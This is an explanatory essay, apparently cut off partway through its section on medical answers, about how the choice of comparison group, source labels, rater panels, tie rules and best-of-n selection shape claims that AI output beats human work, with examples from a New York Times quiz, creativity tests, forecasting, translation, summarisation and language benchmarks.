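# Comparison Groups and Source Labels in Claims That AI Output Beats Human Work

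## What is being compared when AI is said to beat humans

Claims that AI output beats human work mostly rest on preference comparisons, in which people see one piece by an AI model and one by a human, then choose between them or rate each one. Researchers, newspapers and individual authors have run such tests on poems, stories, pictures and advice, and the AI often wins. How much a win means depends on how the organisers set up the test, which headlines usually leave out.

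Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published a widely discussed quiz, "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", in The New York Times on March 9, 2026, as the political scientist John A. Tures recounts in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* Readers saw five pairs of short passages, each with one passage by a published author and one by Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. More than 86,000 people took the quiz and 54% preferred the AI versions, according to *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, a blog post from SmarterX, a company that runs AI events.

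The AI also chose the human passages. The Times said it had asked AI to pick a strong published passage and then write a rival version in "its own voice". The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, quotes that line and complains that not all of the chosen samples are especially good. The five passages came from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, Ursula K. Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, Carl Sagan's *The Demon-Haunted World*, Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* and Elizabeth Bishop's poem "The Fish". The online essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reprints all five pairs, which are only loosely matched. McCarthy's passage is a speech about war being older than man, while in Claude's a boy asks his grandfather why a church has no roof. Bishop describes a caught fish that does not fight, and Claude describes a dead owl at the edge of a field.

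The same essay gives the result for each pair. Claude's passage took 50% of the choices against McCarthy, 49% against Le Guin, 65% against Sagan, 44% against Mantel and 48% against Bishop. The mean is 51.2%, which is lower than the 54% figure. The two figures may date from different days, or the 54% may be the share of people who chose Claude in at least three of the five pairs. The second explanation comes fairly close, since these splits would put about 52% of readers in that group if each reader's five choices were independent. Either way, Claude's lead comes from the Sagan pair. Its share averages just under 48% across the other four pairs, and five pairs are too few to tell which of them is typical.

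Second-hand accounts of the quiz left out most of this. SmarterX concluded that the writing gap has closed. Blockchain News said that the quiz paired articles on similar topics and that human journalists lost, although the quiz contained no news articles. The critic Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, called the quiz a deeply defective experiment whose results people were wildly over-interpreting. But he doubted that anyone would deny that most people probably think well-prompted AI writing reads better when they see it out of context.

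### Five choices behind the result

Anyone who runs such a comparison has to choose who makes the human work, how the works on both sides are produced, who judges them, what the judges know about the source, and what question the judges answer. A different choice on any of these could have changed the 54% figure.

The comparison class is the group of humans whose work the AI has to beat, and the human baseline is that group's result. The class can be crowdworkers, trained professionals or famous authors. The Times used about the most demanding class available, which makes even a near-tie look impressive.

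Even a famous author can be represented by a weak sample. The quiz showed a few sentences from longer works, while Claude wrote each of its paragraphs to stand alone. Nathan Yau of the statistics site FlowingData (2026) pointed out that such short passages do not require sustained coherence, and expected that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence set up a closer match. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that he and three other established authors wrote short stories on one subject, and ChatGPT 5 produced four on the same subject. The stories were about 350 words each, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Both sides had the same assignment, but it was very short fiction, and the authors made their names with novels.

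"AI" in a headline can also refer to either a prompted model or a fine-tuned one. In-context prompting gives a model instructions and perhaps a few examples in its input, with no new training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen texts, such as one author's books. The University of Michigan School of Information draws this distinction in its account of an experiment on imitating authors' styles, in which expert opinion shifted sharply towards the AI when fine-tuning replaced prompting.

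The rater panel is the group of people who judge the work. Expert raters are those with professional training in that kind of work, and all others are lay raters. The Times panel consisted of whoever clicked on the quiz, so it was very large, self-selected and presumably mostly lay. Having 86,000 volunteers makes the estimate of their choices precise but does not correct for self-selection, so the result may differ from what all readers, or all poetry readers, would choose.

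Researchers differ in what they tell raters about who or what made a work. In blind rating, they say nothing about the source. An open label states the true source, and a counterfactual label deliberately states the wrong one, such as a human byline on an AI's story or the reverse. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University used true and false labels with 1,682 people, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). Combining two sources with two labels produces four groups of readers. Researchers can isolate the label effect, the change in ratings caused by the stated source alone, by comparing groups that read the same story under different labels. To isolate the effect of the text, they compare groups that read different stories under the same label.

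Blind raters can still guess where a text came from. The believed source is whatever a rater thinks made the work, whether they were told or guessed, and it can lead them to choose the work they like less. In *AI and beauty*, Wageman liked Claude's church passage better but clicked on McCarthy's after deciding that a person had almost certainly written that one.

The last choice is which question to ask readers. The title of the Times quiz is about who is the better writer, but its instructions, as mleddy quotes them, tell readers to choose the sample they like better, regardless of how it may have been written. A reader may think Mantel the finer writer and still enjoy the other paragraph more. Tures reports getting 60 percent "right", as if the task had been to spot the human. SmarterX states that readers had to identify the source as well as name a preference, which does not fit the instructions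 mleddy quotes. Experiments often measure several things separately. The Michigan account distinguishes how well a text matches an author's style from its overall quality, and an imitation could do well on the first and poorly on the second. The Villanova readers rated both quality and how engaging a story was, but the headline of Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) mentions only engagement.

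### Win rates and average ratings

The win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which raters choose the AI output, and it depends on how ties are counted. Suppose that in 100 comparisons raters choose the AI 45 times and the human 35 times, and call 20 a tie. The AI's win rate is 45% if a tie counts as no win, 55% if it counts as half a win, and about 56% if ties are excluded. If a report doesn't state its rule for ties, readers may not be able to tell whether raters chose the AI more often than the human.

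To compare average ratings, experimenters ask raters to score each work on a scale, then average the scores separately for AI and human works. No rater needs to see both kinds. In the Villanova study, AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, but according to Holloway of the Alliance of Independent Authors, each of the 1,682 participants read only one story. No participant chose an AI story over a human one, so "readers prefer AI stories" is an inference from the averages of separate groups.

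Some studies report both ratings and preferences. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 people two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, without saying which was which. Readers gave the AI texts slightly higher average ratings and preferred them somewhat more often. Because two of the three stories were by AI, a reader choosing at random would pick an AI story 67% of the time. A count of favourites that pools the two AI stories should therefore be compared with 67%, not 50%.

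A win rate of 54% can be far from proof that AI is "better than humans". In an invented example, an AI model writes a poem, five people write one each, and 100 readers compare the AI's poem with each of the other five.

| Human writer | Readers choosing the AI's poem | Readers choosing the human's poem |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 |
| D | 30 | 70 |
| E | 30 | 70 |
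| Total | 270 | 230 |

The AI's win rate is 270 out of 500, or 54%. It beat A and B easily, drew with C, and lost clearly to D and E, who may be the only professional poets among the five. If A were replaced with another writer like D, the same AI poem would have a win rate of 44%.

A win rate also doesn't measure how strongly readers preferred one poem to the other. Suppose readers rated the AI's poem one point higher in the 270 comparisons it won, and the human's poem three points higher in the 230 it won. The AI would win 54% of the comparisons, but its average rating would be 0.84 points lower than the humans', since (270 × 1 − 230 × 3) / 500 = −0.84.

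### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Stronger claims use the word "superhuman". *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term. The term has at least three common meanings: better than the average person, better than a typical professional, and better than the best human. These standards differ widely for skilled work. Most adults have not written a sonnet since school, so a model can write better sonnets than the average person without writing any that would interest a poetry editor.

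The debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, has the same problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions based on outperforming "humans" don't specify which humans, and that their apparent success depends on "quietly choosing a favorable reference class". Definitions that specify a class use different ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale in 2024, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), that compares most levels of AI with skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of that group, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while "superhuman" applies only to systems that outperform 100% of humans.

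Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, place AGI at the level of the median human and superintelligence above any individual. Their example of superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They also equate their median human with the "competent" level of the Morris scale, although that level is the median of skilled adults. In drafting a contract or reading an X-ray, the difference between those two medians is most of the skill that professional training provides.

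Some tasks need no rater panel, because facts or outcomes settle the score. A proof is valid or it is not, and a forecast comes true or fails. The comparison class matters just as much there. Atari video games keep their own score, and AI researchers long reported results on a scale where 0% is a random player and 100% is a fixed human baseline:

normalised score = (AI's score − random player's score) / (human baseline − random player's score)

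*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) objected that this baseline represented a beginner. With the baseline set at 100%, human world records had a median of about 4,400%, while Rainbow, a prominent game-playing system of the time, had a median of about 200%. Forecasting has a similar ambiguity. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that collected answers from both the general public and forecasting experts, and explains that "superforecaster-level" refers to top experts or to their pooled predictions. Even with the same questions and scoring, a model can outperform the public well before it outperforms the experts.

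An objective score can also measure something narrower than the claim. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, did well on the bar exam, but that this did not mean it could practise law as well as a human. The exam is informative about people because those who pass tend to have other abilities a lawyer needs, and that correlation need not hold for a machine.

Poems, stories and pictures have no answer key. Advice can sometimes, in principle, be checked against an outcome such as a tax bill or a recovery from illness, but the outcome may take years to arrive and usually has many causes besides the advice. People who test AI on this kind of work therefore mostly ask raters to judge it, so the scores depend on the raters as well as the work.

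## Which humans the AI is compared with

The choice of comparison class can decide whether an AI output wins or loses, because the output can be well above the human average and still worse than the best work in a small group. Suppose an AI output beats a randomly chosen human's work with probability q, and the human works are independent draws from the same class. To beat the best of n works, the output has to beat all n of them, which happens with probability

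q × q × … × q = qⁿ

An output that beats 90% of people's work has about a 35% chance of beating the best work from ten randomly chosen people, and about a 12% chance if there are twenty.

| People in the group | Output that beats 70% of works | Output that beats 90% | Output that beats 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 34% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 12% | 82% |
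| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |

An output has to beat about 93% of individual works to have an even chance against the best of ten, and 99.3% to have an even chance against the best of a hundred.

The formula applies to one output with a known position among human works. A win rate averages over many outputs, and if those differ in quality, the AI does better against the best of ten than the formula gives. Suppose half of a model's poems beat everyone's and the other half beat 80% of people's. The win rate is 90%, but a randomly chosen poem has a 55% chance of beating the best of ten people, since (1 + 0.8¹⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.55. The human works may not be independent either. Ten stories from one writing class share a teacher and perhaps a style, so the best of them is easier to beat than the best of ten unrelated stories of the same average quality.

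### Picking the best AI output

Selection can favour the AI in the same way. If someone generates ten outputs and submits the best, and quality follows a bell curve, the submitted output will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's mean, which is better than roughly 94% of what the model produces.

If an AI and a group of people are equally good and equally variable, the best of k AI outputs beats the best of n human works with probability k / (k + n). Changing only the number of works compared can therefore raise the AI's win rate from 9%, for one output against the best of ten human works, to 91%, for the best of ten outputs against one human work.

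A model's attempts can vary enough that keeping only the best one changes how it compares with people. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, had 14 models take a word test 100 times each and ranked the results against those of 8,907 people. DeepSeek R1 70B scored below the median person on average, but 34 of its 100 attempts were above the median. Anyone who ran it ten times and kept the best attempt would beat the median person about 98% of the time. This requires a reliable way to recognise the best attempt, which a test score provides, but for poems someone with good taste has to read all ten.

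### Creativity tests

Psychologists have compared AI with people mostly on divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas in response to an open question. In the alternate uses task, people think up unusual uses for an everyday object. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave the task to 256 people online, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and Copy.Ai each did the task in 11 separate sessions. Six raters, who did not know that any answers came from AI, scored the answers' creativity from 1 to 5. Software also measured how far each answer's meaning was from the object's.

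The chatbots' answers had a mean rating of 2.91 and the people's 2.47. The chatbots also led, by 3.61 to 3.18, when Koivisto and Grassini counted only each participant's best answer for each object. Part of this lead came from weak human answers. In 7% of human attempts even the best answer scored below 2, while no chatbot attempt did. The chatbots still led when the researchers left out the lowest-scoring people.

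The paper's title refers to the top scores. People got six of the eight top scores, one for each combination of four objects and two scoring methods. But the study compared 256 people with only 33 chatbot sessions. If the two groups had been equally good and equally variable, each top score would have had an 89% chance of going to a person, and people would have got about seven of the eight. The top scores are therefore weak evidence that the best people were better than the AI. The top scorers were also not consistently the same people. Averaged over all four objects, the highest rating went to a chatbot session, at 3.69, compared with 3.56 for the highest-rated person.

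Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, repeated the experiment in January 2024 with nearly equal numbers, 100 people and 93 chatbot sessions. People no longer had an advantage in the highest scores. Both groups reached the maximum rating of 5, and the AI's highest score for distance in meaning was 1.20, against 1.11 for people. The AI still led on average, but its lead in best answers disappeared when compared with the people who had more time and different instructions.

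*The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) found that GPT-4 gave more original and more elaborate answers than 151 people. Koivisto and Grassini also found an AI lead on average, but their title appears to contradict this because it describes maximum scores.

The largest comparison used the divergent association task, in which people list ten words as different in meaning as possible and software scores the average distance between all the pairs. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 answers from each model with the scores of 100,000 people. GPT-4 and several later models beat the human average, but no model in the selection, which ran to June 2025, reached the mean of the top half of people.

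These groups consisted of the people who had scored highest on the same test, while the models' answers were not selected by score. A random sample of people would also have failed to match the top half. If scores follow a bell curve, the mean of the top half lies 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean, at about the 79th percentile, and the mean of the top tenth lies at about the 96th. The best models were therefore somewhere between the middle and the 79th percentile. This agrees with the paper's finding that GPT-4, with its randomness setting turned up, had a mean score higher than 72% of people's. On this reading, the University of Toronto's headline *AI more creative than most* is accurate. In the same article, Jay Olson, who developed the test, stresses that a large share of people can outperform the models.

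The percentile depends on which people the model is compared with and on the model's settings. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the same task and found that it outperformed 96% of humans. They used a different human sample and had the model always choose its most likely next word. By the formula above, an output at the 96th percentile has a 66% chance of beating the best of ten people, and one at the 72nd has a 4% chance.

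Tests of models newer than GPT-4 show much the same pattern. Haase and colleagues ran 14 models on the alternate uses task in early 2025, and all of them beat the average person, with mean percentiles from 66 to 78. Only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the human top tenth. The models' scores had a standard deviation of about 10 percentile points, whereas people's percentile ranks have one of about 29 by construction. Because the models' scores vary so little, picking the best of ten responses would raise a typical model only to about the 86th percentile.

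*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) uses a different word-association test to compare models with a representative sample of American adults and with professional actors. The models were the top 20 on Arena, a preference leaderboard. They did about as well as the general sample, with no significant difference, but the highest human score (0.850) was above the highest model score (0.825).

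The most recent study, *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), tested 35 models on the ten-word task, including ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.6. It compares them only with the average score of 26,585 people, which was 80.86 with a standard deviation of 6.58. The paper's regression coefficients imply a mean of about 83.5 for Kimi 2.6, which would put it ahead of roughly 65% of people. They imply about 78.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 taken together, which is below the human average. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but newer models have not always scored higher on this test. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo did markedly worse than GPT-4.

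Researchers disagree about how much these results show about creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) objects that the ten-word task mainly measures novelty, and compares models with two baselines that involve no creativity: words drawn at random from a dictionary database, and a procedure built with knowledge of how the scoring works. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes earlier comparisons of people and models as contradictory, probably because their methods differed. It addresses one of these differences by splitting the human participants into more and less creative groups.

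### Forecasting and research

Forecasting, which needs no raters, shows the same effect. In September 2026, AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, with AI systems taking the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

Metaculus ran a separate comparison on questions from May to August 2026, and it ended in a statistical tie. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

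An AI can win the Cup and still only tie with a team of professionals, because the opponents differ. The Cup ranks individual entrants, so its winner has beaten each of them. A team combines several forecasts, and some of its members' errors cancel out. If ten forecasters made independent errors of the same typical size, the error of their average would be only about a third as large. Real forecasters read the same news and make some of the same mistakes, so they gain less, but a team is still usually harder to beat than most of its members. The bots' forecasts were combined too, and the bots were also a selected group, the ten best. The tie therefore doesn't measure how a typical bot compares with a typical professional.

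*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose AI research experiments and interpret the results. It has eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a small language model. The person or model being tested proposes experiments, and the same AI coding agent runs them for everyone. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, three on average, and the best attempt became the human baseline, set at 1.00. Each model's score is an average over six attempts per task. Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, had the highest efficiency score, at 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it matched the baseline result in less than half the computing time.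 Its final results, regardless of computing time, scored 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31).

This comparison favours the humans because it uses the best of about three expert attempts but the average of six AI attempts. In a normal distribution, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Opus 5.5 still did better, so its lead over the average expert attempt would be larger.

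For other models, a comparison with the average expert could reverse the verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, scored 0.92 on final results, and GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 0.89, so all three count as slightly worse than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large spread among their experts but do not state an average score. If three experts on a typical task scored 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, their average would be 0.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score relative to that average would be 0.92 / 0.8 = 1.15. The same work would go from 8% below "human experts" to 15% above them. Scores on final results have doubled every 14.6 months, so a baseline 20% lower would also move the date at which AI overtook the experts nearly five months earlier.

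The lower cost of AI attempts makes selection among them more important. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average and an expert attempt $9,123, so a laboratory could run the model 32 times for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best result. Jaffe and Sherburn did this on a smaller scale, with up to three runs, and kept the one that scored best on a validation set, which is separate from the final test data. This is a fair way to select because a laboratory could do the same before it knew the final result.

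### Matching the class to the question

The average person is the right comparison for questions about ordinary use. Someone who has to give a wedding speech will usually write it alone or with an AI's help, because hiring a professional speechwriter is not an option. Maltese, Pelletier and Guichardaz (2024) addressed roughly this kind of question in *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* They used work from earlier experiments, in which participants had written a text around a list of required words, drawn an alien animal and thought up uses for objects. AI models did the same tasks, and 199 raters generally scored the AI's work higher. The result suggests that many people could get a better drawing from an AI than they could make themselves. It doesn't show that the AI beats illustrators, although "humans" in the title includes them too.

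The "average" human also depends on who took part in the study. Koivisto and Grassini's participants were 19 to 40 years old and signed up through a paid research site, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues balanced theirs by age and sex. Neither group represents the people who actually write poems or think up product names, who are probably better at it than the general population.

Claims that AI could replace workers should be tested against professionals, because an employer considering AI compares it with the person who would otherwise do the job. GDPval, OpenAI's test on office tasks, uses experienced professionals for this reason. An employer learns little from an AI's win over the general public or its loss to the most talented people. Most working copywriters, for example, are not among the best in the world, and they could lose work to an AI that also falls short of the best.

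Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues use the wrong comparison group to argue that fears of AI soon replacing creative professionals are premature. They cite the top scorers on their word test, who remain ahead of every model, but their data don't include occupations, and they call it speculative that the top scorers include many writers and editors. Their tests of actual writing are more relevant. Humans scored higher than the models on haikus and film synopses, and the researchers suggest that these writers probably had advanced skills, unlike the general population that took the word test. In the same study, GPT-4 beat the human average on the word test but lost to the human writers. Because both the task and the people changed, the study can't show how much each contributed to the reversal.

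The best humans are the right comparison group for a claim that AI is "superhuman", and for fields in which only the top work counts. A publisher who takes one manuscript in a thousand has no use for a novel that is better than only 90% of the others. But the expected best score rises with the size of the group. On a bell curve, it is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for three people, 2.5 for a hundred and about 4.4 for 100,000. TasteVal's baseline and the highest score in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data are both the best human result available, but beating the best of three people is much easier than beating the best of 100,000.

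Some of the best human scores are also partly due to luck. A person who comes first among 100,000 on a short word test would probably score lower on a second attempt, and an AI output picked as the best of many would probably score lower if it were rated again. Researchers can reduce this effect by choosing the top people on one test and comparing them with the AI on another.

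## How the human work was produced and selected

A researcher can choose the right comparison group and still collect poor work from it. People do worse when they are rushed or poorly paid, and a text that works well for one purpose may not suit another, as with the book excerpts in the New York Times quiz. Researchers have closely examined the human work used in such comparisons in four fields: language-understanding tests, translation, news summaries and medical advice.

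### Language-understanding benchmarks

Some early claims of superhuman language ability came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. SuperGLUE combines ten English tasks, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Both have public leaderboards that rank AI systems alongside a human baseline. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that humans ranked eighth on SuperGLUE and 30th on the second version of SQuAD, and examined where the human scores came from.

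On almost all the SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a sample of the test questions, while the systems answered all of them. People answered 300 of 1,400 questions in the word-meaning task and 100 questions in each of six other tasks. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, those 100 made up 3% of the test. The human score was 89.0%, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. Because the human score is based on 100 questions, it has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the system's 3.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

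Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour, for a reading task called ReCoRD, to $23.75. Workers on the first SQuAD earned $9 an hour and were advised to finish five questions in two minutes. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may partly explain why systems beat people by a wide margin on ReCoRD. The leaderboard weakly supports this, since humans kept the lead in three of the six SuperGLUE tasks that paid $23.75 and in one of the other four. But the tasks also differed in difficulty, and ten tasks are too few to separate the effect of pay from that of difficulty.

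The human scores also measured different things. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the researchers took a majority vote, often among five people, so the score reflects a group's performance rather than one person's. If each of five people is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. For the word-meaning task, the researchers averaged individual scores instead. For the first SQuAD, they took one person's answer and scored it against the others' answers, so a person could lose marks by choosing a slightly different phrase.

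Some of the answer keys were wrong as well. In one SuperGLUE task, the key accepts "Mass of the object" as a cause of changes in motion but rejects "The object's mass", so a careful reader loses a mark on one of the two. A system trained on the same dataset can learn how the dataset's makers tended to label things, while the human test-takers typically had 20 or 30 practice questions. On the word-meaning task, ChatGPT scored 64.6% without such training, compared with about 77% for the specialised systems and 80% for people.

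Nobody in this case reran the tests with well-paid, well-trained people on the full question sets, so Declerck and colleagues conclude that the claims of superhuman performance lack support. They say they can't claim the opposite either.

### Machine translation

Researchers have re-tested these claims most thoroughly in translation. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported that a Microsoft system had reached "human parity", which they defined as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. They took news sentences from a test set of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Bilingual crowdworkers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning.

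The raters scored three human translations of the same sentences, which had come about in different ways.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best-scoring system | 69.0 |
| New translation that an agency made from scratch | 68.5 |
| Human corrections of Google Translate output | 67.3 |
| WMT's original human translation | 62.1 |

The Microsoft system tied with the new translation and significantly outscored the corrected version and WMT's original, although it also tied with the corrected version in a repeat of the test. If Hassan and colleagues had used only WMT's original, they could have announced a clear win over humans. They had ordered the new translation because they knew the original contained errors. They had also noticed that crowdworkers asked to translate often run the text through an online translator.

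Even the best of the three human versions was at a disadvantage because the raters saw isolated sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave professional translators the same machine output and from-scratch translation, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles. The translators chose which version better expressed the meaning of the Chinese.

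| What the raters saw | Chose the machine | Tie | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

With ties counted as half a win, the machine's win rate fell from 54% on single sentences to 42.5% on whole articles. Only the human lead on whole articles was statistically significant. Since professionals judged both formats, their expertise can't explain the change. A rater who sees only one sentence can't notice inconsistencies between sentences. In one article, for example, the human translator always gave an app's name as "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places.

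Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem with the choice of texts. Half of the "Chinese" sentences were originally written in English. WMT's translators had translated them into Chinese, and the Microsoft system and the human translator then translated them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so it is easier for a machine to translate. Five raters ranked the human translation significantly higher for articles originally in Chinese, while the machine translation ranked slightly but not significantly higher for articles originally in English.

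Toral and colleagues also re-analysed the scores from Microsoft's crowdworkers. The human translation led by about five points out of 100 on sentences originally in Chinese, but had no lead on sentences originally in English. Microsoft's data therefore contained a human advantage on the task named in its paper's title, but including the back-translated English had hidden it.

Professional translations of the same text can differ a good deal too. For *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues ordered another translation of the originally Chinese articles from a second agency, which edited heavily to make the English fluent. A bilingual member of the research team then looked for errors in 150 sentences without knowing which version was which.

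| Sentences (out of 150) with | First agency | Second agency | Microsoft system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| A missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| An incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| A word-order error | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The second agency's translation left out words in more sentences than the machine's did. When professional translators compared the two agencies' versions of whole articles, they judged the first agency's more accurate 64% of the time and the second's 27%. Only the first agency's version beat the machine's on accuracy by a statistically significant margin, but the two results were close, with the human version getting 104 of 200 votes in one test and 100 in the other.

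WMT changed its method in 2019 to use original source texts and to give raters access to whole documents. A system that had beaten the human translation from English to Czech in 2018 then lost to it, according to the 2020 paper.

Newer systems have since matched human translation under the stricter rules. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) placed the human translation in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs. A year later, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) placed it there for only six of 15, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro equaled or beat it in ten. The sources were original texts, and raters saw each passage within its document, so the flaws that critics pointed out in 2018 no longer explain the machine's success.

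The quality of the human work is still an issue, because different sponsors paid for different language pairs and used different agencies. From English to Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini scored 77.6. From English to Russian, the human translation scored 70.5 and Gemini scored 83.4. Part of this reversal must come from Gemini's weaker Icelandic, but the human Russian translation may also have been poor. Two AI models graded the human translations and gave the Russian one the lowest average. This is weak evidence, because they also gave a low grade to the Icelandic translation, which human raters ranked first.

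Kocmi and colleagues say in a footnote that professionals made these translations, but the work doesn't necessarily get as much revision as a sworn translation or a published novel. Their results therefore support the claim that the best AI matches or beats ordinary agency work in many languages. They are weak evidence about a literary translator who spends a year on a book, especially as the English "literary" texts were two chapters of one amateur story. A researcher who re-marked 40 documents in Serbian thought the official ranking might have underrated the human translation, but still found Gemini's clearly better.

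WMT's 2026 evaluation is less useful for this question. WMT (2026) announced that it would encourage translators to start from machine output, and that many language pairs would have no human translation at all. The organisers of a related task, which uses the same texts, told participants that any reference translations would be machine output that people had edited or software had selected, so a system that beats such a reference has beaten another machine. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that in one such set, 99% of the chosen translations were unedited output from AI models.

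### News summaries

WMT's human translators knew they were translating, but the "human summaries" in two standard news summarisation datasets are text that journalists wrote for other reasons. CNN/Daily Mail uses the bullet points that accompany articles on those two sites, and XSum uses the bold sentence at the top of a BBC story.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 articles from each dataset for *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. Three crowdworkers rated each summary, whether it came from a human or one of ten language models. OpenAI models trained to follow instructions, including Instruct Davinci, got the best overall results.

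| Summary | Rated faithful to the article | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail bullet points | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Instruct Davinci, same dataset | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| BBC opening sentences (XSum) | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Instruct Davinci, same dataset | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |

The model scored far higher than humans at summarising the news, but bullet points don't need to form a paragraph, and they read as disjointed when run together. In one example, about an expensive handbag, the brand name appears only in the last sentence. The BBC sentences did worst on faithfulness, probably because an opening sentence introduces a story and can contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

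The poor summaries also made the AI's own summaries less faithful. When Zhang and colleagues gave Instruct Davinci five XSum summaries as examples, the share of its summaries that raters found faithful fell from 97% to 77%. Training on such summaries may also have made the older, specialised systems worse, so the datasets could distort comparisons between machines too.

For a fairer test, Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers through the website Upwork to summarise 100 of the articles. New raters judged these summaries about as good as Instruct Davinci's overall. The AI's earlier large lead disappeared when the human summaries came from people who were trying to write summaries.

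The freelancers and the model tied on average, but each rater consistently preferred one or the other. The freelancers paraphrased more, while the model mostly copied phrases from the article and joined them, so the raters may have been choosing between two styles. The model dates from 2022, and current models might well beat the same freelancers.

### Medical answers

In the best-known medical comparison, the human answers came from doctors volunteering on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Ayers and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum*, gave ChatGPT 195 questions that these doctors had answered. Health professionals compared the answers without being told the source and preferred the chatbot's in about 79% of evaluations.

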